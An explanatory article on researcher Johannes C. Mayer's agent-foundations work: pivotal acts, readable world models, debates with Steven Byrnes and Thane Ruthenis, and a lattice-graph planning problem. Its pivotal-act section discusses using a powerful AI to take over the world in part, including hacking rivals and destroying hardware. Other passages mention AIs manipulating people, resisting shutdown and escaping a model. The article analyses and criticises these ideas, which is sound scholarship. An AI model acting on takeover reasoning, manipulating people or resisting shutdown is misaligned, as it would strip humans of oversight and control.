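# Johannes C. Mayer's writing on agent foundations and how to do alignment research

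## Who Johannes C. Mayer is and what the work is for

Johannes C. Mayer is an independent researcher in Germany who works on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it is very capable. Most of Mayer's writing is on LessWrong, an internet forum where people have long debated the dangers of advanced AI. It deals mainly with how a machine could build a model of the world that people can read, and with how to do research on a problem that nobody yet knows how to state. Mayer does this work because of a concern that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, could kill everyone. On the EA Forum, a related site, Mayer's profile lists the job as "AGInotkilleveryone Research".

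Mayer developed games before working on alignment. Mayer estimates having spent between 1,000 and 2,000 hours programming in Unity, a widely used game engine, and would still like to make one particular game if AGI posed no danger. It would improve on Redstone, the system of wires and switches that *Minecraft* players use to build working circuits. A player could build a small adding circuit once, turn it into a block, and then place copies of it instead of wiring each one from scratch. Mayer's interest in packaging mechanisms for reuse carried over to the later work, and abstraction is the first topic Mayer invites EA Forum readers to discuss.

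Mayer took part in the second round of MATS, a mentorship programme for new alignment researchers then called SERI MATS, in the stream of the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Mayer confirms this in *My Advice for Incoming SERI MATS Scholars*, a post of 3 January 2023. As Mayer understood it, Wentworth wanted to produce researchers who could find fruitful new directions by themselves. The round had 31 scholars and seven mentors and ran in the summer of 2022, with five weeks online and eight in Berkeley, according to *Thomas Larsen*, a MATS page about another of Wentworth's scholars.

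Mayer also took part in AI Safety Camp, a part-time, mostly online programme in which small teams work on AI safety projects for about three months. Nicky Pochinkov's *AISC 2024* (2023), a list of proposals for the camp, names Mayer as lead of a project called "The science algorithm" and says Mayer was looking for two or three teammates. The project went ahead, and Mayer posted a ten-minute talk about a small part of it, *The Science Algorithm AISC 2024 Final Presentation*. *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports 159 participants and a staff of two, so the organisers are unlikely to have reviewed each team's results in depth. Mayer's role is therefore evidence that they thought the proposal worth running, but of little more.

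There is even less evidence about Mayer's funding. In *All of Johannes C. Mayer's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's collection of these exchanges, a commenter quotes Mayer's LinkedIn page as saying "I've been funded by LTFF." The quotation doesn't include an amount, date or purpose. LTFF is the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants for work on risks to humanity's long-run future. EA Funds, which ran it, has since replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, according to its announcement, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

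Mayer appears to have published no formal paper. The public record consists of a long biography page, posts, short notes and many comments. It extends into 2026, when Mayer was commenting on the funding site Manifund and gave Wentworth's MATS stream qualified praise. Much of this writing is thinking in progress, and a remark in a comment thread may be a first attempt at an idea rather than a settled view. Under one of the posts discussed below, Mayer admits to being "somewhat confused", looking back, about what the article was for, but is glad to have published it because so many nearly finished pieces never come out. Mayer also has about a million words of private notes.

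### Alignment, agent foundations and world models

Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) explains why someone might approach AI safety through definitions. It begins with what he calls the obvious stupid idea, which is to have people label plans or outcomes as good or bad and train an AI towards the good ones. This can fail because people sometimes mislabel, so training favours whatever looks good to them, even when it is bad. The AI may also learn a proxy that matches the labels during training but not elsewhere. Wentworth compares this to humans, who use condoms even though evolution selected them for reproductive fitness.

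Neither fault necessarily does much harm in a weak system. The harm comes with optimisation pressure, when a system searches hard for ways to score well. Goodhart's law is that a proxy stops being a good proxy when people or machines optimise for it. Wentworth tells the story of a Soviet nail factory whose planners rewarded it for the number of nails and got tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got lumps of steel.

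Wentworth argues that not every measure has to break in this way. Suppose an engineer worries that a device leaks secrets by radio, and designs it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. Correlation captures only linear relationships, so a clever eavesdropper can still recover information from higher-order statistics. If the engineer instead achieves zero mutual information, which is possible only when the two signals are statistically independent, no eavesdropper can learn anything from the leak.

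Agent foundations research seeks definitions of that quality for notions such as agent, goal, optimisation and world model. With an exact definition of a goal, a researcher could in principle inspect a trained system for goals its makers never intended. Wentworth acknowledges that people had working markets and unbreakable ciphers long before they had the mathematics of either, but he replies that they also got both wrong, repeatedly and sometimes disastrously. The AI failures he fears look fine at first, so without the right definition nobody would notice them until too late. This is a good reason to want the definitions, but it does not show that they exist for something as untidy as human values. Wentworth allows for this by suggesting substitutes, such as an exact account of "do what I mean".

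Mayer's central concept is the world model, a system's internal description of its surroundings, which it uses to predict and plan. For example, a robot that finds its way across a room needs an internal representation of the walls and chairs. Mayer expects that any AGI would have to build a world model because the ability is so useful, and therefore studies world models to learn about systems that do not exist yet.

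Wentworth's own plan, which he restates every year or so, most recently in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), gives an idea of where such research might lead. He wants to clear up the basic confusions about agency and abstraction, enough to make interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained network) work reliably, then look for a good target among an AI's internal concepts, and then point the AI's own search at it. Most of the effort so far has gone into abstraction. Wentworth thinks that some summaries of the world are natural, in the sense that any mind would do well to use them. In a box of gas, collisions amplify every small uncertainty about the molecules until only quantities such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict what happens next, whether the observer is a human or an alien. One commenter doubts that the idea extends to what people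 care about. Love and humour may be natural concepts for a human mind and much less so for an AI's, in which case the search for a target could fail. Mayer shares Wentworth's conviction that understanding has to come first, but he would like to design the process that forms an AI's concepts, whereas Wentworth plans to search the concepts an AI already has.

### The aim

Mayer's stated aim on the EA Forum is to work out how intelligence functions in order to build a system that can carry out a narrow pivotal act. A pivotal act is one that ensures that nobody builds a misaligned AGI. Mayer put it more plainly to a web developer after a LessWrong gathering in 2024: the system should be capable enough to prevent others from building misaligned AIs, and people should understand it well enough to be sure that it would not kill them. (The web developer had not been considering alignment work, and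 went on to work with Mayer for perhaps fifty hours.)

Mayer wants a watertight case that a particular system will be aligned, or as near to one as possible, and thinks the only way to get one is to deeply understand the algorithms involved. In the best outcome, according to Mayer's camp proposal, a person could write the whole system the way a programmer writes a sorting algorithm, as an explicit program that never modifies itself. Mayer acknowledges that this is far off, since researchers do not even have a clear idea of what they need to understand.

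The aim is a little less daunting because the AI is meant to be narrow. A reader of Mayer's main post on the subject points out that an AI with one limited task should be easier to build than an open-ended agent meant to bring about everything humanity would want on reflection. Much of the dispute over pivotal acts is about whether the task of stopping everyone else can stay limited.

### Pivotal acts and taking over the world

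In *Pivotal Acts Might Not Be What You Think They Are* (5 November 2023), Mayer complains that the term "pivotal act" makes people think of deploying an AGI to take over the world. Mayer had talked to two well-known researchers in or near the field who disliked pivotal acts. Mayer says both focused on the danger of releasing a powerful AI, and neither discussed how to stop other people from building a misaligned one.

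Mayer defines the act as anything that takes humanity out of the danger zone for existential risk, especially from AI, and into a position from which it can flourish. A global institution that regulated AI effectively would qualify. So would eating ten bananas in sixty seconds, if that somehow kept a misaligned AGI from ever being used. Eating bananas gives no one power over others, so taking power isn't part of the definition.

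Mayer grants that many real candidates might look like taking over the world. To guarantee that no misaligned AGI arises anywhere, something has to constrain what the whole world does, which requires a great deal of control. In this sense, Mayer writes, it is necessary to take over the world "at least to a certain extent". Mayer argues that critics who prefer regulation also need an entity with great power for the regulation to succeed. Other critics prefer to study the inner workings of neural networks, which Mayer considers useful but not enough by itself to stop a careless developer.

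Mayer gives two examples of pivotal acts that need little power to carry out. In the first, you upload yourself into a computer, run a million times faster, copy yourself at will and edit your own brain. You could then take control of the world, or solve alignment and leave control to an aligned AGI. Either way, somebody or something ends up with enormous power, and Mayer added in the comments that there are fewer than ten people whom it would feel really safe to upload. The second example is an article so clear and infectious that nobody who reads it could build a misaligned AGI by accident. Control is then spread across the readers' brains. In reply to a commenter, Mayer agreed that this works if the article's contents reach everyone who might otherwise make the mistake, now and in the future, and if none of them wants to build a misaligned AGI on purpose. Mayer thought it might work even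 without the second condition, by creating enough support for effective regulation. Writing the post changed Mayer's earlier view that every pivotal act must put some entity in a position of great power.

Another commenter objected to the word "act", arguing that if AI develops over months or longer, many steps by people and AIs will together reduce the risk, and that talk of one decisive act sounds authoritarian. Mayer replied that this is a matter of naming. Actions X, Y and Z can be defined as a single action ω = [X, Y, Z] that performs them in order, and a plan can also include steps that depend on how earlier ones turn out. He required only that the whole plan save humanity with very high probability. One reader's suggestion, that a failed AI takeover with many deaths might frighten governments into a lasting ban, fell short of this requirement. Mayer put the chance of that outcome at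 probably under 10 per cent, since governments might conclude that they had better build their own AGI first.

The critics object to how a team planning a pivotal act would behave. *Pivotal Act Intentions* considers a team that plans to shut down its rivals by force, which includes hacking their computers, destroying AI hardware with tiny robots, running machine-made media campaigns and making threats. The essay argues that such a team has to hire people who will at least tolerate a highly adversarial stance towards the rest of the world, and that this would probably do harm long before the team carried out its plan. A companion essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, keeps the same goal but argues that many institutions and states should each contribute to it. Change can then come piecemeal, and no single group alarms others by preparing to transform the world alone.

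A commenter on *Pivotal Act Intentions* considers the best-known example of a pivotal act, in which an AI melts the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. Every government would then regard the team as an enemy and start rebuilding the factories, so the AI would have to be able to defeat every army, and the team would then have to persuade the governments or replace them. The commenter suspects that an AGI that could do all this safely would be hardly easier to make than a fully aligned one. If so, the narrow act loses most of its appeal as a shortcut.

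Correcting the definition removes the purely verbal part of the quarrel, because a process across many states that reliably prevented misaligned AGI would be a pivotal act in Mayer's sense. Mayer is also right to ask the critics how their process would stop the last developer who refuses to join. But the correction does not reassure people who fear a takeover. They are worried about acts that somebody might really attempt, unlike the banana example, and Mayer's own plan, in which a few researchers build a system strong enough to stop everyone else, is close to what they have in mind. Mayer also notes that whether a plan is pivotal depends on whether it would work, and that people can misjudge this. A team that misjudged it could seize a great deal of control without making anyone safe. The watertight case for alignment would considerably reduce that danger if anyone could produce it, but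 the rest of the world would still have had no say in what the system's makers intended.

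## A world model that people can read

### Predicting a system and repairing it

Researchers often think of a very capable AI as an expected utility maximiser, an agent that chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted value. The usual argument is that an agent that chose differently would accept some series of trades that left it certain to lose something it values. In a short note, Mayer grants that one can describe any system's behaviour this way, but complains that the description does not show how to make a misaligned system aligned.

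Mayer's example is an AGI that runs in the cloud under homomorphic encryption. This technique lets a function operate on encrypted values just as it would on the originals, according to *Innovative financial designs utilizing homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation* (2023). Someone watching the machine that runs the AGI therefore couldn't read any step of the computation. Mayer supposes that an observer has watched the AGI's behaviour for a long time and can predict it well by treating it as a maximiser. The observer is also assumed to be out of the AGI's reach, since running it would otherwise probably be fatal. If the AGI is misaligned, the observer still doesn't know which part of the computation to change.

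So a person can be able to predict a system but unable to repair it. But in this example, the encryption prevents the repair. Even a perfect theory of the AGI's insides would not help without the key, so the example cannot show which theory the observer needs, or even that the observer lacks one. With the key, engineers might try to repair the AGI by further training, which changes a neural network without anyone knowing what its individual numbers mean. Mayer therefore also needs to claim that nobody can trust such repairs in a very capable system. Wentworth's argument about faulty labels and proxies is a good reason to think so, but it does not depend on the encryption.

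### From abilities to an algorithm

Mayer starts with the abilities that any AGI would need and picks world modelling as the main one. The next steps are to list the properties that a world model must have for an AGI to use it, and then to design an algorithm that produces models with those properties. A researcher can test each version of the algorithm on benchmarks for particular properties and revise it, so the work gets some of the feedback of ordinary engineering.

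One of these properties is factoring, which means splitting a description into reusable parts. If a room contains two robots of the same make, a factored model describes the robot once and points to that description twice, adding only what differs, such as where each robot stands. Players in Mayer's imagined game could similarly turn the adding circuit into a block and reuse it. Mayer expects any AGI to factor its model as humans factor their concepts.

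In *Goal*, a post inviting people to join an AI Safety Camp project, Mayer describes two places where the algorithm should look for structure. One is the change from one state of the world to the next, where "grab object" is a useful high-level action that covers many small movements. The other is a single state, where "tree" is a useful concept. The algorithms would stay constant while the world model changes, which should make the system easier to reason about.

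The system's behaviour can change even if its code does not, because it plans with a model that keeps changing. Mayer has described an AI that acts as its makers intend, and even predicts that it always will, but becomes misaligned later as it settles into a stable state. Banning self-modification removes one way this could happen, but the AI could still become misaligned through what it learns.

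A commenter on *Goal* warned against studying only the parts of intelligence that are easy to see. For example, someone might divide the mind into separate faculties for recognising a sofa, working out how to rotate it through a doorway and moving the muscles. This doesn't explain where the concept of a sofa came from, or why the person wants to avoid damaging the door. Mayer agreed, and suspected that most early AI researchers had made this mistake. He said the main problem was how to construct the world model, which addresses where the concept came from but not why the person cares about the door.

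Mayer's biography page lists other routes to the same understanding. One is a practical approximation of Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction. Another is a "world-model-microscope" that could find the world model inside anything, including a bacterium or a human brain. Mayer would also like exact definitions of wanting, trying, caring, honesty and deception, because in Mayer's view each word fundamentally refers to some algorithm that runs in the brains of humans or other animals. But people may well use one word for several unrelated processes, and then there would be no single algorithm to define.

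Research on existing AI systems gives some reason to doubt that readable structure will appear without special effort. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that researchers who look for a coherent world model inside a language model, such as a representation of an Othello board, find scattered rules of thumb, some of which may contradict each other. Freeborn (2026) argues that deep learning systems often understand what they model, in that they track real regularities and predict reliably, but that their internal symbols do not match the parts of the thing they represent and their understanding does little to unify different facts. This is a reason to design for readability, as Mayer proposes, but it also counts against Mayer's expectation that any AGI would factor the world as people do, since these systems predict well without doing so.

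### Which knowledge to keep

Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and favours the short ones. In the standard version, a program of *L* bits gets a weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. If the process behind the data is a program of *N* bits, the method makes fewer than *N* errors before it predicts perfectly. No computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will finish.

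Mayer acknowledges that this method already factors the world, since a program that describes an agent once and refers to it twice is shorter than one that describes it twice. But a short program can still be hard to follow. Mayer wants to constrain the search so that every model has a similar structure. People could then learn that structure once, and afterwards would need to understand only each model's content.

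Mayer also thinks that Solomonoff induction has nothing to say about which knowledge is worth having. Imagine a part of the world that contains a gun. The method converges on a program that predicts every possible observation, including what someone would see after stuffing a banana into the muzzle and firing. It is much more useful to know that a gun can kill people and animals. A system with only *n* bits of memory has to choose, and Mayer asks how to find the model that gives its owner the most power over the world, in the sense of letting them reach the greatest number of states. Mayer does not write this as a formula, but one version would be to choose

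*M*\* = the model *M* of at most *n* bits that maximises |*R*(*M*)|,

where *R*(*M*) is the set of states that an agent can reach if it plans with *M*.

The example shows that a real system needs something more than Solomonoff induction. It doesn't count against Solomonoff induction as a theory of prediction, since the theory assumes unlimited memory and time. The number of reachable states may not be the right measure of how valuable knowledge is, because it depends on what counts as a separate state. A banana can be splattered in a great many ways, and if each is a separate state, knowledge about bananas may be rated very valuable. To avoid this, someone must first group the states into kinds that matter, which is a large part of what the world model was supposed to do. The criterion also favours knowledge that gives power, including knowledge of how to manipulate people, which Mayer would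 want a safe system to do without.

### The exchange with Steven Byrnes

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher interested in brain-like AGI, challenged the proposal at length in the comments on *Goal*, some time after mid-October 2024. He first argued that the project is impractical if programmers must type in facts such as "tires are black". If a learning algorithm instead picks up such facts from unlabelled data, he argued, the result will be a giant structure full of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". The AI's goals would then refer to entities that people struggle to interpret, and people would find it hard to guess what the goals would mean in a new situation.

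Mayer replied that even entries like these would be a lot of progress, because people did not understand the internal structures of neural networks at all. Any model of the whole world will be hard to read because of its size. Mayer thinks that general rules could help, just as avoiding "goto", a command that jumps to another place in the program, makes C code easier to follow. Someone who understood the learning program very well might even be able to constrain the structure of what it learns in ways that guarantee something about alignment.

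Mayer ideally wants the world-modelling program to have no unlabelled parameters, meaning numbers whose meaning nobody has assigned or knows, though the world model it builds would still have many. Byrnes answered that machine learning already works this way. People write and can read both the code that learns and the code that uses what was learned. In a large language model, the learning code is backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and the code that uses the result is the forward pass, which turns an input into a prediction. Only the learned weights are inscrutable. The same would be true if the system stored its knowledge in a Bayes net, a graph of variables and the probabilities that connect them.

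Earlier in the exchange, Mayer had argued that it does not matter if nobody can read the model directly, as long as people can ensure that it has certain properties by changing the code that generates it. Machine learning as Byrnes describes it does not give people this control, because an engineer can follow every step of backpropagation and still not know which concepts a network will form. But Mayer could not say what the properties would be, and admitted not knowing the one used as the main example, which would keep dangerous minds out of the world model. An AI that modelled a hostile agent in enough detail might in effect contain a copy of it, and the copy might try to escape.

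Byrnes thinks this exotic failure is unlikely and fairly easy to prevent. He is much more worried about an AI whose parts all work as designed but which carries out a plan to wipe out humanity because it has marked the wrong things in its world model as desirable. Another commenter made a better case for Mayer's approach. If people knew how to design a search process that worked for any target, they could choose the target, whereas AI companies select for structures that nobody understands, with targets already built in. Someone replying agreed that this would be an advance, but pointed out that the AI could still extend its goal to new situations in unpredictable ways.

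Byrnes and Mayer also disagreed about a post in which Wentworth argues that deep learning systems are no less interpretable than systems built on logic or probability. Mayer found it a weird post, because it says only true things and yet suggests a conclusion that is "totally wrong". Mayer's counterexample is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. A Python programmer can add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 12. A neural network may do the same task with Fourier transforms. Roughly, it turns each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/12 for some whole number *k*, and combines the angles with identities such as

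cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the Fourier method works without calculating a remainder. Mayer says this method would be harder to understand than the obvious one even if someone wrote it in Python.

The example shows that one program can be much more readable than another that does the same task. Byrnes objected that it is a special case, because the obvious program has no unlabelled parameters and an AGI would need some to do any real-world task. He suggested comparing an image classifier with 100 million weights to one with 5 million lines of Python and a million nonsense variable names. The Python is only slightly less inscrutable. Mayer replied that it is easier to prove things about code than about a neural network, and that code can be automatically rewritten into a clearer program that does the same thing.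 Mayer also guessed that some readable image classifiers need only a few hundred lines, but admitted to not having looked at them closely.

Byrnes has the stronger argument here. A few hundred lines cannot be enough for a system that recognises tens of thousands of kinds of object, and no rewriting can remove the complexity that the task requires. He also doubted that proofs would help much with safety, since the real world is not part of any formal proof system.

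Mayer suggested two ways to control a system whose structure people understood. An algorithm could find the minimum set of concepts a task requires, which for very many tasks would leave the AI unable to think about manipulating people. People could also limit how deeply the AI searches through plans. Byrnes answered that manipulation is useful for almost everything. Even the best way to design a better solar cell involves getting people to hand over resources for more experiments, and an algorithm that can work out how an engine functions can also work out human psychology. He said limiting the search doesn't help much either, because nobody knows at what depth the dangerous plans begin, and they may be simpler than the plans people want. He compared Mayer to someone who expects to find a perpetual motion machine once they understand string theory, even though general principles rule out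 such a machine regardless of the details of string theory.

Byrnes's most serious objection is that success could make things worse. He expects the kind of algorithm Mayer wants to need far less computing power than language models do, probably by orders of magnitude, and thinks AGI is possible on a single consumer graphics chip. Many people could then run it, and governments would find it much harder to control. It would also learn from less data, which suggests its ability would rise fast, leaving people little time to gain experience with mediocre AGIs. Language models at least rely on human concepts and do some of their reasoning in words.

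Mayer agreed about the danger of cheap AGI and proposed to "try super hard" not to leak the code. Secrecy would not stop other people from finding the same algorithm, and it makes progress hard for outsiders to judge. In a passage that a commenter quoted, Mayer imagines a video of an algorithm that learns *Minecraft* from scratch in a couple of days, without neural networks, and then finds a diamond in under an hour. Anyone could see from such a video that the algorithm was significant, but Mayer does not have such an algorithm and would not make it public.

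When Mayer remarked that every way of building an intelligence faces the problem of alien contents, Byrnes took this as a reason to solve that problem before building one. He suggested assuming that the world model is a Bayes net and working out what would make an AI advise a person rather than manipulate them. This requires no new algorithm, so it does not bring AGI closer. Mayer felt that this was a different activity from the one that had been giving him ideas. That is a fair reply about how he thinks, but it does not reduce the danger.

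### Could a theory of alignment be a recipe for AGI?

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, worried that the project amounted to advancing capabilities now and working out alignment later. Mayer replied that nobody can reason coherently about a system without knowing how it works. Mayer said that working out alignment first might be safer, but that it seemed slower and there was no time for it while others were building AI. In Mayer's view, anyone who found the algorithm before learning to steer it should ideally not run it. Mayer compared the order of work to learning how a computer functions. A student should start with logic gates rather than modern memory chips, because someone who does not understand computers may not see why storing a bit matters.

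Thane Ruthenis, who also works on agent foundations, doubted that anyone could work out alignment before working out how to build AGI. Ruthenis argued that to keep a changing, intelligent system on target, people need to know how it will change, and that the principles limiting those changes are the ones a programmer would need to make the system generally intelligent. Ruthenis concluded that a robust alignment scheme "would likely be trivial to transform into an AGI recipe".

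Mayer accepted that this might be true of a full solution, but didn't think it was true of every part of one. One example is the stop-button problem, which is to design an AI that neither prevents people from shutting it down nor tries to get itself shut down. Mayer thinks a theoretical solution to this problem would reveal much less about how to build an AGI than a method for learning a world model of *Minecraft* would. Ruthenis agreed.

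This answer is awkward for Mayer's own project because, of the two topics, world modelling would help a careless developer more. Mayer argues in its defence that it would probably also help a lot with the stop button, and that researchers who work only on the safer topics develop worse models of intelligence and think more slowly as a result. If so, the choice depends on whether researchers can keep what they learn to themselves.

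### Ruthenis's standalone world models

In September 2025 Ruthenis published *Research Agenda*, a plan that, like Mayer's, aims for a world model that people can read. It does not mention Mayer, and it draws on the theory of natural abstractions, which Wentworth works on. Ruthenis wants a world model that stands alone, with no agent using it to pursue goals. The model should contain enough knowledge to get humanity out of danger from AGI, such as instructions for uploading a human mind. Uploading is also Mayer's example of a narrow but pivotal task. Reading the model should be like studying a vast body of code while learning new physics from a textbook.

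Mayer wants people to understand the program that does the learning, while Ruthenis is concerned with what the learning produces and leaves open how it does so. Ruthenis's approach is partly a response to the failure of earlier AI systems that tried to learn by manipulating symbols. Ruthenis thinks they failed because the right symbolic structure is hard to find by search, even if it exists.

The proposed method is compression. The shortest complete description of a large and varied body of data would state shared features only once, so a powerful enough compressor would have to discover abstractions. Ruthenis would measure the length of the description in a language people can already read, such as Python. If the compressor found a better language for describing the universe, it would have to define that language in Python first, and the definition would count towards the total length. A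 neural network would be a long definition, because the compressor would have to specify every parameter separately. Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to be a chain of steps, each simple to someone who has understood the ones before.

This partly answers Byrnes's point about a million meaningless names. A reader could trace an unfamiliar name back through its definitions to ordinary Python. This works only if the universe allows such a chain of definitions. As evidence that it does, Ruthenis notes that people can keep very little in mind at once, yet they understand a body through its organs and cells and a large program through its modules. But a commenter pointed out that short programs are sometimes harder to understand than long ones, and Ruthenis conceded that the hope depends partly on the universe being understandable.

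Ruthenis considers the theory well developed only for learning how a higher-level thing depends on its parts, as a person depends on cells. The compressor must also recognise a familiar thing when its parts change. For example, a glider in the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, remains the same glider as it moves from one set of cells to another. The problem is circular, because the compressor needs some abstractions to recognise such things, but it needs many examples already recognised as the same thing to learn abstractions. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about how to break this circle by sorting the raw data. The agenda nevertheless optimistically estimates that the whole project will take three to five years, and suggests that mathematical AIs could save years of work once the theory is formal enough.

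A commenter familiar with program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that fit given data, thought the plan would need a major revolution in that field. Researchers there have used neural networks and hierarchical representations for years, and the commenter could not see what Ruthenis would do differently. Ruthenis chose to answer in private, so the objection still has no public reply.

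Byrnes objected that a system could go on learning about the world forever. It could discover more about wrinkly shirts than any human has ever known, and he argued that only an agent that wants something has a reason to think about anything else. This is a version of Mayer's problem of the gun and the banana. Ruthenis would have people solve it by choosing the training data and combining the model's concepts themselves, much as someone can imagine a triangular lightbulb without having stored the idea beforehand. Mayer's criterion of reachable states would let the system choose what to learn about, but the system would then choose whatever gave it the most power.

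Ruthenis also shares Mayer's worry about minds inside the model. A commenter argued that agents affect the world too much for anyone to predict it without modelling them, and that some of them might suspect they are in a simulation and act on it. For work on biology or physics, Ruthenis would leave agents out of the data. For other work, an exact definition of an agent might make it possible to ban agents from the model. Mayer told Byrnes that such a defining property must exist, but neither Mayer nor Ruthenis has yet said what it is.

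## Two technical projects: planning in a huge graph and visualising neural networks

### The Science Algorithm

Mayer's AI Safety Camp project, "The Science Algorithm", aimed to find readable algorithms like these. Mayer announced it on 13 November 2023, according to *AI Safety Camp*, LessWrong's index of posts about the camp. In the summary in *AISC 2024*, Mayer contrasts the project with deep learning, in which a simple program searches for a network's weights but the result is neither simple nor understandable. Mayer wanted to work out the algorithms of intelligence directly instead.

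Applicants didn't need much mathematics. Mayer asked that they be able to recognise symbols such as ∑ and ∧, prove simple statements, write programs of several hundred lines, and come up with algorithms or reimplement known ones. They also had to be willing to challenge Mayer on anything questionable.

Linda Linsefors's *AI Safety Camp 2024* (2023) describes how the teams worked. Mayer was a research lead. Research leads chose their teams, guided the projects and changed the plans when they failed, while doing the same research as everyone else. Teams met weekly from 15 January to 28 April 2024, and each member committed to at least five hours a week, or about 75 hours in total. Mayer's talk at the end of the camp refers to his short post *Vector Planning in a Lattice Graph*, which is about finding a route through an enormous graph.

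### A route of 900 steps

In the post, somebody wants to get to a sandwich. Each vertex (point) of the network is a possible state of the world, and each edge (line between two points) is a way to get from one state to the other. The network is a lattice graph, meaning its points form a regular grid, which can have any number of dimensions. For example, if a machine has two dials and each action turns one dial by one notch, its states form a two-dimensional grid. Mayer considers a grid with 100 dimensions and a side length of 10, which is equivalent to a hundred dials with ten positions each.

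The obvious way to find a route is breadth-first search. It looks at every point one step from the start, then at every point two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The time this takes grows with the number of vertices plus the number of edges, so it works well on a small grid. But the large grid has 10<sup>100</sup> vertices. Mayer generously assumes a computer that checks a billion of them per second, or about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> per year. It would need

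10<sup>100</sup> ÷ (3.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>83</sup> years

to go through them all, and the Big Bang was only about 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> years ago. Yet no two points are far apart. Even between opposite corners, the shortest route takes nine steps in each of the 100 dimensions, or 900 steps.

Mayer's shortcut is to use coordinates. Subtracting the coordinates of the start from those of the goal gives a vector that points from one to the other, at a cost of 100 subtractions. The program then takes whichever edge lines up best with this vector, updates the vector and repeats. If two edges line up equally well, it takes the one anticlockwise of the vector. On a flat grid, a walk from (1, 1) to (4, 3) goes as follows:

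| Position | Remaining vector | Move |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 2) | right |
| (2, 1) | (2, 2) | up, by the tie rule |
| (2, 2) | (2, 1) | right |
| (3, 2) | (1, 1) | up, by the tie rule |
| (3, 3) | (1, 0) | right |
| (4, 3) | (0, 0) | none |

The best-aligned edge is always the one along the dimension with the greatest distance left to cover. The total distance left is |*g*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>| + … + |*g*<sub>*n*</sub> − *x*<sub>*n*</sub>|, where *x* is the current position and *g* the goal. Each move reduces this sum by one, and no move can reduce it by more, so the route is as short as possible. "Anticlockwise" has no clear meaning in 100 dimensions, but any fixed way of breaking ties will work. The longest journey requires about 900 × 100 = 90,000 comparisons, which Mayer's imaginary computer would finish in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

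The exact rule matters less than the coordinates. One commenter pointed out that if edges can only be followed in one direction, any edge that leaves the goal reachable is as good as the best-aligned one. If edges go both ways, any edge that brings the walker closer is equally good. For example, going right three times and then up twice is one of ten shortest routes from (1, 1) to (4, 3).

Missing edges are a bigger problem. Suppose a wall removes the edges from (3, 3) to (4, 3) and from (3, 4) to (4, 4), and the walker takes the best-aligned edge that remains. At (3, 3), the wall blocks the step right to the sandwich. Up and down are equally good, so the tie rule sends the walker up to (3, 4). The best remaining edge from there leads back down to (3, 3), so the walker goes up and down forever. Breadth-first search would find the five-step route through (4, 2). In terms of the dials, a missing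 edge is a dial that jams while another dial is in a certain position. Most real tasks include conditions like this, such as a door that won't open until someone turns the key, so a practical planner would have to combine Mayer's rule with some kind of search.

Such combinations already exist. According to *Efficient Optimal Search of Euclidean-Cost Grids and Lattices*, many robot navigation programs build an approximate grid of their surroundings and search it with Dijkstra's algorithm or A\*. A\* uses an estimate of the distance left to decide where to look next, and it can find paths around walls. The paper speeds up the search by using the known structure of the grid to consider fewer neighbours at each point. These programs build the grid themselves, so they have coordinates from the start. Mayer's problem is harder because it doesn't come with any.

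### Finding the coordinates

Mayer ends the post with three open problems. The graph is too big to store, since the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. It is not obvious how to compute the embedding, which assigns coordinates to the points, from vertices and edges alone. Even with infinite memory, a computer could not go through all the vertices to compute the embedding.

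Storage is the least serious of these, because a program can compute parts of a graph as it needs them. NoGraphs' *Concept & examples* describes a library that does this. The user supplies a function that takes a vertex and returns its neighbours, and the library never stores the graph. For the hundred dials, this function would be a few lines long, but it would probably describe each state by the positions of the dials, which are already the coordinates.

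The embedding is also easy to find if the edges have consistent labels, though the post doesn't assume they do. Mayer calls a lattice graph edge-regular if each label points in the same direction from every vertex. There are two labels for each dimension, so the 100-dimensional grid has 200. A program could start at an unknown point, follow the edges labelled "left" until it reached the border, and count the steps to get the first coordinate. Doing this for every dimension takes at most 900 steps.

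A commenter, faul_sname, claimed that even without labels, a program can find any vertex's coordinates with as high a probability of being right as one likes, using far fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> computations. In faul_sname's version, every edge leads towards one corner, the origin. faul_sname said the program only needs to be able to list the edges at a vertex, follow an edge to the next vertex, and check whether two vertices are the same. The order of the list varies between vertices, so the first edge may run along the 57th axis at one vertex and the 22nd at another.

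Mayer was confused by this and asked whether a function that returns coordinates was simply the missing embedding. faul_sname offered to give a hint or spoil the puzzle, but the thread contains neither. One method that works is to look for small squares. Two edges from the same node, one along axis A and one along axis B, lead to two nodes that have exactly one next node in common, the opposite corner of the square. The edge from the node reached along axis A to that corner must therefore run along axis B. By repeating this comparison, a program can keep track of each axis as it moves and follow one axis to the border while counting its steps.

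The program must also label the axes the same way for the start and the sandwich. To check this, it walks down every axis except one until it can go no further, then follows the last axis towards the origin. It ends at one of the 100 nodes next to the origin, which identifies the axis. Each walk takes at most 900 steps and each step takes fewer than 10,000 lookups, so finding all 100 coordinates of a point takes fewer than a billion lookups. So faul_sname was right, and Mayer's second and third problems have a solution for a complete grid.

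faul_sname's own solution came with conditions, and the method with squares needs much the same ones. Every node must belong to the lattice, because a gap can destroy a square. The lattice must have borders, because otherwise there is nowhere to count from, and it must be short in each dimension, because the program has to walk to the border.

### Where such a graph would come from

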